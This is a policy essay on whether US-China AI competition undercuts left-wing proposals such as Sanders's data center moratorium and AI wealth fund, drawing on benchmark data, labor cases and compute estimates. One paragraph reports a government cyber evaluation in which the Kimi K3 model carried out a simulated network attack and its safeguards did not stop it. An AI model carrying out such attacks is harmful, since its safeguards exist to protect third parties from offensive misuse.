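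That is a gap of 18 points, or 28%. Artificial Analysis had made its index harder in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private, so the gap does not mean that Chinese AI became much worse in two months. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Have American Models Pulled Ahead Again?"), an article by the Chinese entrepreneur 祁瑞峰 (Qi Ruifeng, 2026).

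In CAISI's results, the gap between GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. On problems in the style of a high school mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test that asked the models to rewrite working programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Easy tests make the gap look small because both models score near the maximum, and developers can prepare for public tests. An average that includes many easy tests will make China look closer to the United States than it is on difficult work.

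Kimi K3 had similar trouble with difficult work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, the American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying, so a model can be useful to an army or a criminal without being the best in the world.

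The gap may now be growing. The Business Times reported in late November that GLM-5.5 was behind schedule, and that Moonshot expected its major releases to come a year or more apart, rather than every six months, if it lost access to overseas computing power. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months. The American lead at the end of 2026 is therefore probably six to nine months, and it is larger on long, difficult tasks than on routine ones. Chinese companies have stayed this close for more than three years with worse chips, which suggests that they are trying hard to keep up.

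### Whether it is an arms race

"We are at war with China. We are in an AI arms race," Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, told Wall Street analysts in February 2025. Palantir sells AI to the military. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, replied that profit drove this "so-called arms race".

Profit and fear can be motives at the same time, though, and Food & Water Watch's argument about finish lines doesn't apply here, because an arms race doesn't need one. The question is whether each country is building more because of the other, and there is good evidence that the United States is. Defense companies and officials cited China when they called for more military AI, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Biden's national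 security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States needed "to keep as large a lead as possible" in advanced technology.

The Chinese half of the pattern is clearest in older technologies. According to Bequelin, the 1991 Gulf War showed Chinese leaders that their army was decades behind, and they ordered it to prepare for high-tech regional wars. In 2001 an American spy plane made a forced landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China learned from its equipment how much the United States could intercept. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance followed in 2013. Bequelin argues that together these shocks accelerated the development of China's satellite navigation system and cyber forces. None of this was about AI, but a government that reacted to American power in this way three times could easily do so again. Some on the other side of the debate consider it settled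 that the two countries are in a race. In a June 2026 Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson wrote that AI had produced two barely controlled races, "one between around a handful of companies, and the other between two superpowers". Food & Water Watch would agree with him that the companies are racing.

### How much of the denial survives

The evidence that the United States and China are rivals and commercial competitors is overwhelming, and there is at least half of an arms race. Critics who deny there is a race are right that China's government has not publicly made AGI or superintelligence a goal and does not appear to be organizing the country to get there first. Food & Water Watch went further and treated Chinese language models as a side effect of the country's work on robots, but the Chinese companies' statements and products contradict this.

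The surviving part still helps left-wing critics. If there is no finish line, a country can recover from falling behind, so it is reasonable to weigh that loss against higher electricity bills or the dangers of AI itself. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar argument that if American labs built superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow closely, and the United States would be unlikely to keep its monopoly, just as it could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

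But a finish line could exist even if Beijing isn't aiming for it. If AI speeds up AI research, the country with the best models can use them to build better ones, and a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. This may have begun. The testing group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, probably in large part because Anthropic was using AI to do its research. Qi worries that the gap could change from a fairly stable delay into a lasting difference in speed, though he thinks there is too little evidence yet to say that it has. If it does, coming first will matter a great deal, even to a government that only wanted better factories. Critics who rely on there being no finish line are therefore making a claim about China and a less certain prediction about the technology.

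A race can also become real because both sides believe in it. American officials who think China is racing restrict its chips and speed up their own programs. Chinese officials see a rival trying to hold them back, so they invest more in domestic chips and models, and the Americans take this as proof that they were right. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has studied the race narrative, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Transformer reported one sign of this from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

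This makes the denial hard to use as a reply to the China argument. Persuading both governments that they aren't in a race could help end one if both would rather hold back and each is speeding up only because it expects the other to. It wouldn't help if either government would press ahead even after the other had stopped. Persuading only Americans would leave the Chinese still believing in a race. Food & Water Watch seems to have recognized that its denial might not convince everyone, because it also asked whether a race would be worth winning if victory meant mass misery under a few very rich technology owners.

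## Whether an American lead would serve workers and democracy

The China argument depends on the assumption that an American lead is better for people than a Chinese one. Politicians usually make this point with the word "we". Senator Rick Scott of Florida told the Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington meeting of lawmakers and technology executives, in March 2026 that China's government wanted "to destroy our way of life" and that "we" had to be able to outcompete it in AI (Fortune, 2026). Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made the same appeal the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration. He told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer.

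This "we" includes both Scale AI's shareholders and a call center worker whose job AI may take. If an American lead kept the United States from losing a war, both would benefit, but the shareholders would get far more of the profits. Critics on the left have therefore asked who would get the money, and whether American AI is as democratic as people who make the security case assume.

### Who would get the gains

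Critics who argue from class say that the gains from AI go to its owners, so the United States could win the race while most of its workers lose. A Food & Water Watch article, which Common Dreams also published as *The AI Race With China Is a Lie Told by Big Tech*, calls the real contest "us versus Big Tech" and predicts that most people will end up living on handouts. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote in June 2025 that companies were racing each other "to deploy consumer-facing, job-killing AGI as quickly as possible", Axios (2025) reported.

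Critics reason that an AI company gets ahead by selling software that does more work for less money. Employers buy the software to save on wages, and the savings go first to the AI company and the employer's shareholders. Workers get a share only if prices fall, if they can bargain for higher pay, or if the government taxes the profits and spends the money on them. Bargaining gets harder when software can do the job. Beating China guarantees none of these conditions, so many American workers could become poorer even if American companies dominated the world market.

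A few people already own much of the industry. According to a summary of Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the eight richest Americans, all of whom it calls "AI oligarchs", have a combined wealth of more than $2.9 trillion. That is more than the poorest 59 percent of households have together.

D.L. Jacobs, a member of the Marxist group Platypus, gave an older version of the class reply in the magazine Compact in February 2025, just after DeepSeek's success shook American technology stocks. Jacobs cited John Stuart Mill, who doubted that machines had ever lightened anyone's work, and compared the quarrel over whether DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's data to "schoolyard bullies squabbling over lunch money". But Jacobs complains that companies hold AI back by putting it behind paywalls and using it only where it is profitable. Someone who believes this will want more AI under different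 owners, so the class reply doesn't by itself support a moratorium or a pause.

Workers might still be worse off if America lost its lead, since a small share of a large gain may be better than nothing. *Breaking the Stranglehold* (Sinha 2026), a pamphlet from the Marxist research institute Tricontinental, argues that rich countries used the profits from their technological monopolies to sustain their "post-war social compromises", and that losing those profits will bring them stagnation and inequality. Sinha, who admires China, welcomes the change because he thinks it will free poorer countries. But an American worker who believed him would have a reason to want the monopoly to last.

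### American values

On democracy, left-wing critics reply that American AI also serves surveillance and war, so an American lead would not automatically help democracy. Investors and executives often claim that it would. Joshua Kushner of the investment firm Thrive Capital told a Washington audience in 2025 that the best AI "needs to be built with American democratic values", according to Newcomer.

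Murphy went to Silicon Valley that March and met AI companies, investors, whistleblowers and academics. He wrote afterwards that he "could divine very few 'American values' (juxtaposed against 'Chinese values')" guiding the work there, and that talk of ethical AI was "just whitewash", as Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* recounts. He had also watched executives such as Altman praise regulation in his office, then back away from it once Trump returned to power. This is one senator's impression, but the change of position he describes suggests that the companies' values depend partly on who is president.

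Antiwar groups point to what the government buys. Palantir signed a ten-year, $10 billion agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, three months after winning a $30 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Kirshenbaum's *The War Intervention*, published by the antiwar group CodePink, cites both. The Army and Air Force also plan data centers on military land in at least six states, according to Win Without War's *Stop the Pentagon’s Warfare-Powering AI Data Centers*. The magazine Turning Point reported in May 2026 that American law enforcement had begun watching protests against AI and data centers.

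The military examples will not persuade people who make the security case, because they want AI to strengthen the American military. The ICE contract and the surveillance of protesters are more damaging to their case, since they concern power over people inside the United States. In *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it*, Alpert (2026) goes further and argues that American technology companies are copying China's partnership between corporations and the state. His example is Jensen Huang, who spent much of a 2025 conference speech praising Trump, much as Chinese executives defer to Beijing. The resemblance is real, but an American executive who refuses to flatter the president risks much less than a Chinese executive who defies the Party.

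### What critics could lose

The strongest objection to both replies is that critics of AI, and the workers they speak for, would have much less freedom to organize under Chinese influence. China bans independent unions and allows only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls. Bequelin writes in The Ideas Letter that the authorities have let private life become much freer while consistently refusing to allow "any form of independent organizing". By Food & Water Watch's own count, opponents in the United States defeated more than $130 billion of proposed data centers in 2026, and no Chinese group could openly run a national campaign like that against a government priority.

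China has also gone further than any other country in using digital technology for repression. In Xinjiang, a western region where most people once belonged to Muslim minorities, the authorities began a campaign in 2016 that by some estimates put up to a tenth of the non-Han population in camps. Bequelin describes how police fed face recognition, phone tracking and biometric records into a system that sorted people for prison, indoctrination or surveillance. Cain (2023) told a Senate committee that China's government, with help from companies including Huawei and ByteDance, was trying to spread such surveillance around the world.

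This evidence shows that China's government is worse for organized labor and for dissent. For the China argument to hold, an American lead in AI must also protect people from that government. The lead came too late for people in Xinjiang. Bequelin notes that the surveillance there predates the turn to AI, so having the best models didn't let the United States prevent it, though better AI could make it worse. China's success directly affects government critics in countries that buy Chinese surveillance equipment. The effect is weaker in the United States, because a Chinese company could not repeal American labor law even if it sold the world's most popular chatbot.

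The argument about China becomes strong if AI gives the leading country decisive military power, as Aschenbrenner expects. China could then threaten other countries' freedoms whatever their laws said, and American workers would have much to lose even if they had gained little from the lead. The class and democratic replies are therefore more convincing to someone who expects AI to be an important technology like electricity than to someone who expects superintelligence soon. Most people who want superintelligence banned expect it soon, so they have to rely on their claim that nobody would control it.

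### Disagreements about China

Left-wing critics also disagree about China itself. In *What Should the Left Do About China?*, Klion (2022) describes a dispute in the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), the largest socialist organization in the United States. Promise Li, a member born in Hong Kong, wanted its International Committee to condemn the closing of Hong Kong's largest independent labor organization. The committee's subcommittees voted about three to one in a straw poll to say nothing. Anlin Wang, who co-chaired one of them, worried that others would use a statement as "left-wing support for the broader anti-China effort". The same fear affects arguments about AI, because supporters of that effort can quote any criticism of Beijing.

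Some writers consider China's approach better. Sinha contrasts American companies, which he says chase monopolies and the high prices they bring, with a Chinese state that makes its companies compete on cost. He praises DeepSeek for releasing a cheap, open model, and he admires a Xiaomi factory in Beijing that makes a phone every three seconds and runs in the dark because nobody works on the production floor. He doesn't discuss unions or what happened to the people who used to make phones. The class reply would apply to the same factory if an American company had built it.

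Sinha's account of monopoly is also selective. Chinese companies may compete hard with one another, but he himself reports that China processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, the metals used in magnets and weapons. This is also monopoly power, though held by a state, and he celebrates how Beijing used it in 2025 to make Washington suspend a trade rule.

CodePink makes the milder claim that China isn't dangerous. Megan Russell, who coordinates its China campaign, argues in *Tech Race, Resource Wars, and the Cost of Militarization* (CounterPunch, 2026) that China's rise worries "the ruling class and business elite" but poses no real threat to the American people. She wants the United States to treat China as a development partner. She is right that American bases span the globe while China's forces concentrate on their own region, but that does little to reassure Taiwan, which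 is in that region. She also writes that China has stayed out of conflict for nearly fifty years, but a clash on its border with India killed 20 Indian soldiers in 2020. Both CodePink and Tricontinental have received money from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, according to a Fox report carried by the Michigan radio station WHMI, though their claims can be checked regardless of who funded them.

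If Sinha or Russell is right, the China argument fails because a Chinese lead would be harmless or even welcome. Their view implies ending export controls and sharing technology. It gives little support to limiting AI itself, since Sinha's ideal is rapid automation under a socialist state. Americans who accepted it would also have to overlook a great deal, including China's treatment of the Uyghurs, the largest of Xinjiang's Muslim minorities. When Klion asked Vijay Prashad, Tricontinental's director, about the Uyghurs, Prashad compared their treatment to past policies toward Indigenous peoples and called it "the price that people pay" for ending poverty.

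Others on the left oppose both governments on behalf of workers in both countries. Li co-founded the Lausan Collective, which publishes left-wing voices from Hong Kong. Andy Liu, a historian in the group Critical China Scholars, told Klion that the left's position "should be critical of all governments". Jacobs, who thinks the real conflict is not between Washington and Beijing, takes a similar position on AI, as does Whittaker in the 2021 essays with Ahmed and Kak. This view implies the same demands everywhere, such as an end to AI surveillance of workers in Hangzhou and in Ohio. Its supporters are also best placed to answer the objection about repression, because they can accept it in full.

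A campaign against both governments is hard to carry out in practice. Tobita Chow, who directs the activist group Justice Is Global, began by building solidarity between American and Chinese workers, but told Klion that Beijing's crackdown on labor activists had made the work impossible to do safely. Because Chinese workers mostly can't press their government for limits as American workers can, such a campaign will put most of its pressure on the American one, which is what people who make the China argument fear.

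Murphy, by contrast, accepts the competition and wants to set its terms. He wrote that "of course" America should want the jobs and political power that come with dominating the AI market, and American standards for the technology. But he argues that an unregulated industry would deliver neither, and he called the claim that regulation would make America lose the race a "fraud". Someone with this view can support safety rules, labor standards, public ownership and export controls, but will struggle to defend a long moratorium or a permanent ban if China keeps developing AI.

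Matt Duss, then a foreign policy adviser to Sanders, saw a risk in this reasoning. He told Klion that Americans "don't need China as a justification" to strengthen their democracy and should do it because it is right. If politicians defend a labor standard as a way to beat China, it is vulnerable once someone shows that it slows a company down.

### Chinese rules and Chinese workers

The AI Now Institute replied early on that China regulates its companies too. Some critics go further, claiming that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does and protects its workers better.

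The first half is largely true. The United States has no general federal law on AI, while China has several sets of binding national rules. Since March 2022, companies that use algorithms to recommend content have had to let users switch the recommendations off, and companies that use them to assign work have had to protect workers' pay and rest. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to respect "core socialist values", and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

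Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier under these rules, so checks before release do not have to cripple an AI industry. But much of the rules' strictness serves censorship. The 2023 rules, for example, forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so an American critic who worries about losing control of a powerful model inside a laboratory would find little in them to copy.

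The best evidence that China protects workers comes from a case in Hangzhou, a center of the Chinese AI industry. A man surnamed Zhou joined a technology company there in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, earning 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. His work included matching users' questions with language models and filtering out illegal content, according to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The company decided that AI had changed the job and offered him another post at 15,000 yuan, a 40 percent cut. Global Neighbours reports that the company fired him when he refused.

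The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld a ruling in Zhou's favor and publicized the case on April 28, 2026. It held that the company's reason for firing him was not downsizing or operating difficulties, and had not made it "impossible to continue the employment contract", in the words Fortune quoted. The company had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan (about $38,000), according to Jungco's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (2026). A data mapping worker in Beijing had won a similar case in 2025. The arbitrators reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI and was making its employee bear the cost, according to NPR's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026).

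An American in Zhou's position would usually have no claim, because in almost every state an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. Chinese workers have better protection on this point, and Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) called the rulings a significant precedent. But the court's reasoning could still let a company in real financial trouble cut staff, and NPR expected China's weak economy to lead more employers to seek savings. Zhou also had to contest his dismissal alone, because he could not have joined an independent union to bargain over AI before the company used it against him.

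People without a regular employment contract have less to rely on. Chinese AI companies need large numbers of annotators, who label data and rate models' answers. The essay *Machine Decision is Human Decision* argues that the machines' intelligence comes partly from these workers, and repeats an industry saying that products sold as AI are almost all human labor. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that vocational schools were supplying students to do this work as low-paid interns.

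The Chinese state has both helped and punished delivery drivers. In 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described how delivery platforms' algorithms kept cutting the time allowed for each trip, so drivers ran red lights to avoid fines. The 2022 rule on algorithms that assign work came after a public outcry over such conditions. But in February 2021 the police had detained Chen Guojiang, a driver who ran online groups where thousands of drivers exchanged advice and complaints. Both responses fit Bequelin's account of Chinese politics, in which officials look for grievances that might cause unrest and then accommodate, channel or suppress them.

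In a 2025 *People's Daily* survey cited in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, about 72 percent of young Chinese respondents worried about finding good jobs and about the effects of AI, a concern second only to the cost of housing and living. Left-wing critics can fairly cite the Hangzhou ruling as a protection that Americans lack, but they can't cite China as a country where workers have a say over AI.

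### Sanders's wealth fund

Sanders's response to the class problem is to make the public an owner. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the Senate on June 18, 2026, would give a public fund half of every large AI company. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, AI chips or advanced robots. They would provide the stake by issuing new shares. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the government, halving everyone else's stake. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

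A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint directors to the companies' boards. Those directors could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. One commissioner would represent labor, but the president would pick that person from a list drawn up by the Senate majority leader, and unions would have no formal role in the choice.

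*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. That comes to $350 billion a year. If the fund kept its shares, the money would have to come mainly from dividends. The fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in total dividends. Fast-growing AI companies tend to spend their money on chips rather than dividends.

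The bill would change who owns AI companies without pausing development, but it could still slow development, so the China argument may still apply. Sanders said that the American people must have "the ability to slow it down", and the commission could try to use its votes to do so. The tax could also slow investment. His office calls it a one-time tax, but under the bill the government would receive an equal number of shares whenever a company issued more. If a company raised $1 billion from investors to buy chips, half of any value the chips created would go to the fund, so its private owners would gain only if the chips added more than $2 billion to the company's worth. Borrowing would avoid the problem, but not every AI company can borrow enough.

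Critics disagree about who would be in charge. American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, expects political agendas to dominate board decisions. Boulard (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership* that Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, thinks the "tech oligarchs" would keep control and the government would gain only a conflict of interest. Schneier may be closer to the truth, because the commission, with exactly half the votes, could block many decisions but could not outvote private owners who voted together.

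The conflict of interest is the more serious problem. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute doubts the government could stay neutral as an owner, because it also buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. Voters would have a conflict too. If they each received a yearly payment that rose with the value of AI companies, any rule that slowed those companies would reduce their payments. The fund would make it more accurate to say that "we" are winning, but it might also make people less willing to slow down.

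The idea has support outside the left. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds that would share AI's gains, and Trump has suggested that the government take stakes in AI companies. But Sanders told Fortune in June that his bill had no official cosponsors. The fund is legally compatible with the superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar proposed three months later, but the $1,000 payments would probably shrink if Congress passed both, because the fund's $7 trillion valuation depends partly on investors' hopes for the systems the ban would stop.

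## Whether limits at home would give China the lead

A limit on American AI gives China the lead only if it slows the United States more than it slows China, and lasts long enough to use up the American advantage. The best Chinese models trail by roughly six to nine months. The American advantage in computing power is much bigger, so a limit on computing power may take years to matter, while a limit on training better models could matter within months.

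### Workplace and safety rules

Rules about how employers use AI mainly affect the industry's customers. A warehouse barred from using software to set its workers' pace buys a little less software, and the AI company trains its next model as before. Many such rules could shrink the home market, but American companies have plenty of revenue to spare. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

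Safety rules apply to the developers themselves and require them to spend money and time. The expense is small for an industry whose capital spending Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year. If a testing law cost each of ten developers $100 million a year, the total would be about 0.1 percent of that spending.

Time matters more, though delaying a release does less damage than slowing research. If the government takes a month to test each finished model, customers get every model a month late, but the company can train the next one in the meantime, so the delay stays at a month. A rule that took up a tenth of researchers' working time would be worse, because the delay would grow every year.

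Much therefore depends on how long approval takes. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would require the federal government to approve AI products as "safe and effective", as it does new drugs. The Food and Drug Administration aims to finish a standard drug review in about ten months. If AI reviews took that long, American laboratories would still have the better models, but Chinese models as good as those under review might reach the public first.

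The AI Now Institute argues instead that shielding the biggest American companies from antitrust law makes the country less competitive. A company without serious rivals has less reason to improve, and it can buy or squeeze out newcomers. The industry is concentrated enough to make this a reasonable worry. Five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all of their computing power from these and other cloud companies. They therefore depend on suppliers such as Google that sell competing models.

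The record since 2023 only partly supports AI Now's argument. China's dozens of competing labs have stayed close to American ones with far fewer chips, which suggests that rivalry helps. But the United States has kept its lead while ownership of the chips became more concentrated, and OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier by renting computing power from the biggest tech companies. AI Now's argument is a good answer to lobbyists who say antitrust would help China, but it works against a moratorium, because a halt to construction would leave most of the world's AI chips with five companies and stop newcomers from building their own data centers.

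### What the Moratorium Act would stop

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, would take effect the day it became law and bar anyone from beginning or continuing "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers". Companies could keep running existing data centers and training models in them, but they probably could not replace old chips with better ones, although the bill does not define "upgrading".

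The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI "at scale", another term it leaves undefined. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) shows how low the 20-megawatt threshold is, reporting that xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed 300 megawatts. The ban could cover a large weather-forecasting computer, and the bill does not exempt the military.

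To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that require AI products to be approved before release, protect electricity customers, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the gains with them. The laws would also have to bar new data centers from receiving subsidies or worsening climate change, let nearby communities reject them, and require the jobs they create to be union jobs. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium.

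Some of these conditions may be impossible to guarantee. It is hard to see how a data center that runs on natural gas could avoid worsening climate change. But Congress itself would decide whether it had met the conditions, and it could repeal the act if China began to catch up. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reported that Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic cosponsors.

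### How much computing power each country has

Analysts often count AI chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the rated computing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. By that estimate, the United States leads by about seven to one.

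Other ways of counting give different ratios. Not counting smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, which gives the five big American companies alone a lead of about 14 to one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The smuggled amount could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

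Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, often legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them in data centers outside China. All these figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese computing are incomplete and that its own figures, which count only verified systems, should be read as a minimum.

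China is also adding chips slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 23 million. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei's latest chip does about half as much arithmetic as an H100. The company compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system, but its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

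*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy and the United States and its allies dominant in chips and cloud computing. An American moratorium would stop the United States from building powered data center sites, which China can already build, but it would not directly give China the chips it lacks.

### How long the lead would last

The time a halt would take to use up the lead is easy to calculate roughly. Suppose one country has *R* times as much computing power as its rival and stops adding to it, while the rival doubles its own every *d* months. After *t* months the rival has 2^(*t*/*d*) times what it started with. The two are level when this equals *R*, which happens after

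*t* = *d* × log₂(*R*) months.

Here log₂(*R*) is the number of doublings it takes to grow *R*-fold. In the 2025 supercomputer data, the United States had 75 percent of computing power and China had 15 percent, and performance doubled every nine months. With *R* = 5 and *d* = 9, parity comes after about 21 months.

With Epoch AI's newer shares, *R* rises to 7.2. China's doubling time is harder to estimate, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives only worldwide growth. Worldwide capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which again means a doubling about every nine months. China's share of the chips has been falling, however, so its own doubling time is probably longer. If China had 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and gained only Huawei's output in 2026, its capacity would grow by 44 percent that year, which means a doubling every 23 months. This is an upper estimate, because it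 leaves out imports, smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers.

| Assumption | *R* | *d* (months) | Months to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 supercomputer data | 5 | 9 | 21 |
| Chips in each country, China growing at the world rate | 7.2 | 9 | 26 |
| Chips that companies own, China growing at the world rate | 14 | 9 | 34 |
| Chips in each country, China gaining only Huawei's output | 7.2 | 23 | 65 |

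A moratorium would thus have to last at least 21 months, and possibly more than five years, for China to match the United States in computing power. After one year the United States would still have about two to six times as much as China. Even the longer estimates assume that China can keep doubling its computing power. To close a sevenfold gap starting from the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips, China would have to add the equivalent of about 12 million more, or 14 times what Huawei will make this year.

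The formula leaves out several things that could shorten or lengthen these times. Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer chips. The ratio would stay the same if both countries had them, but if only China had algorithms that were twice as efficient, parity would come one doubling time sooner. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so if its chips delivered only half their rated performance compared with American ones, China would need one more doubling. Renting chips abroad would bring parity closer, as would the aging of American data centers, because chips fail and the act would bar companies from upgrading the centers.

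A bigger problem is that the formula compares the United States under a moratorium with the United States today, although the country would keep building without one. If American capacity continued to grow at the world rate of 2.6 times a year, a one-year moratorium would leave the country with less than half the computing power it would have had otherwise. IFP estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. A supporter of the China argument can fairly say that a moratorium would give up growth in computing power when the American advantage in new chips is unusually large.

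### Offshoring and the export ban

A moratorium on its own would encourage companies to build elsewhere. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the largest projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe add up to almost 24 gigawatts, with more sites of several hundred megawatts planned in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan. Moving a project from Virginia to Malaysia would reduce the strain on Virginia's electricity supply, but the emissions would move too. Chinese companies might also gain, since ChinaTalk finds that they rent more computing power from projects in Southeast Asia than from anywhere else abroad.

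A state or local ban cannot stop a company from building in the next state or county, or in another country. More than 100 communities had adopted such bans by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Because companies can build elsewhere, these bans do little to reduce the nation's total computing power, so the China argument has little force against them.

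The federal bill tries to keep AI development from moving abroad. It would ban exports of chips, and of computers and other products containing them, for use in AI data centers or in training and running AI at scale. The ban would cover every country without laws comparable to those Congress must pass to end the moratorium. Probably no country has such laws today, so Britain and Japan would lose access along with China. Sanders's office presented the ban as a way to stop the global race.

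The ban's effect would depend largely on whether it covered chips that never enter the United States. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Existing American controls cover some foreign-made chips because those chips rely on American technology. The Commerce Department could try the same approach with the ban, but this time it would cut off allies.

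The ban would end legal sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. In theory, this could matter a great deal. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. IFP calculated that unrestricted sales could cut the American advantage in computing power produced in 2026 to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

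The sales had barely begun. AI Central reports that American rules required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for operations abroad. In April, it adds, the commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from the sales. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that Chinese commentators also feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. The ban would therefore have little immediate effect, but it would stop a future administration or a change of mind in Beijing from reviving the trade.

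The effect on smuggling might be larger, even though smuggling is already illegal, because smugglers usually divert chips that have gone to another country legally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. If American chips stopped going to Malaysia, middlemen there would have far fewer to divert.

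The bill does not mention renting chips, so Chinese companies could keep using the roughly one million H100-equivalents they already access remotely, including any in the United States. The export ban would still slow the growth of this supply, because new data centers abroad would need new chips. The ban would not affect Huawei's production. The bill also doesn't name chip-making machines, which earlier controls restrict.

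Together, these effects would probably slow China, but they would also damage the American chip industry. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. The act would bar American data centers from installing them as upgrades and would bar their sale to nearly every foreign data center. Nvidia would lose most of its sales and much of the money it spends on designing better chips. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will remain three to four years behind through 2030, assuming Nvidia keeps improving. If a long moratorium stopped that improvement, Huawei could catch up at its current pace.

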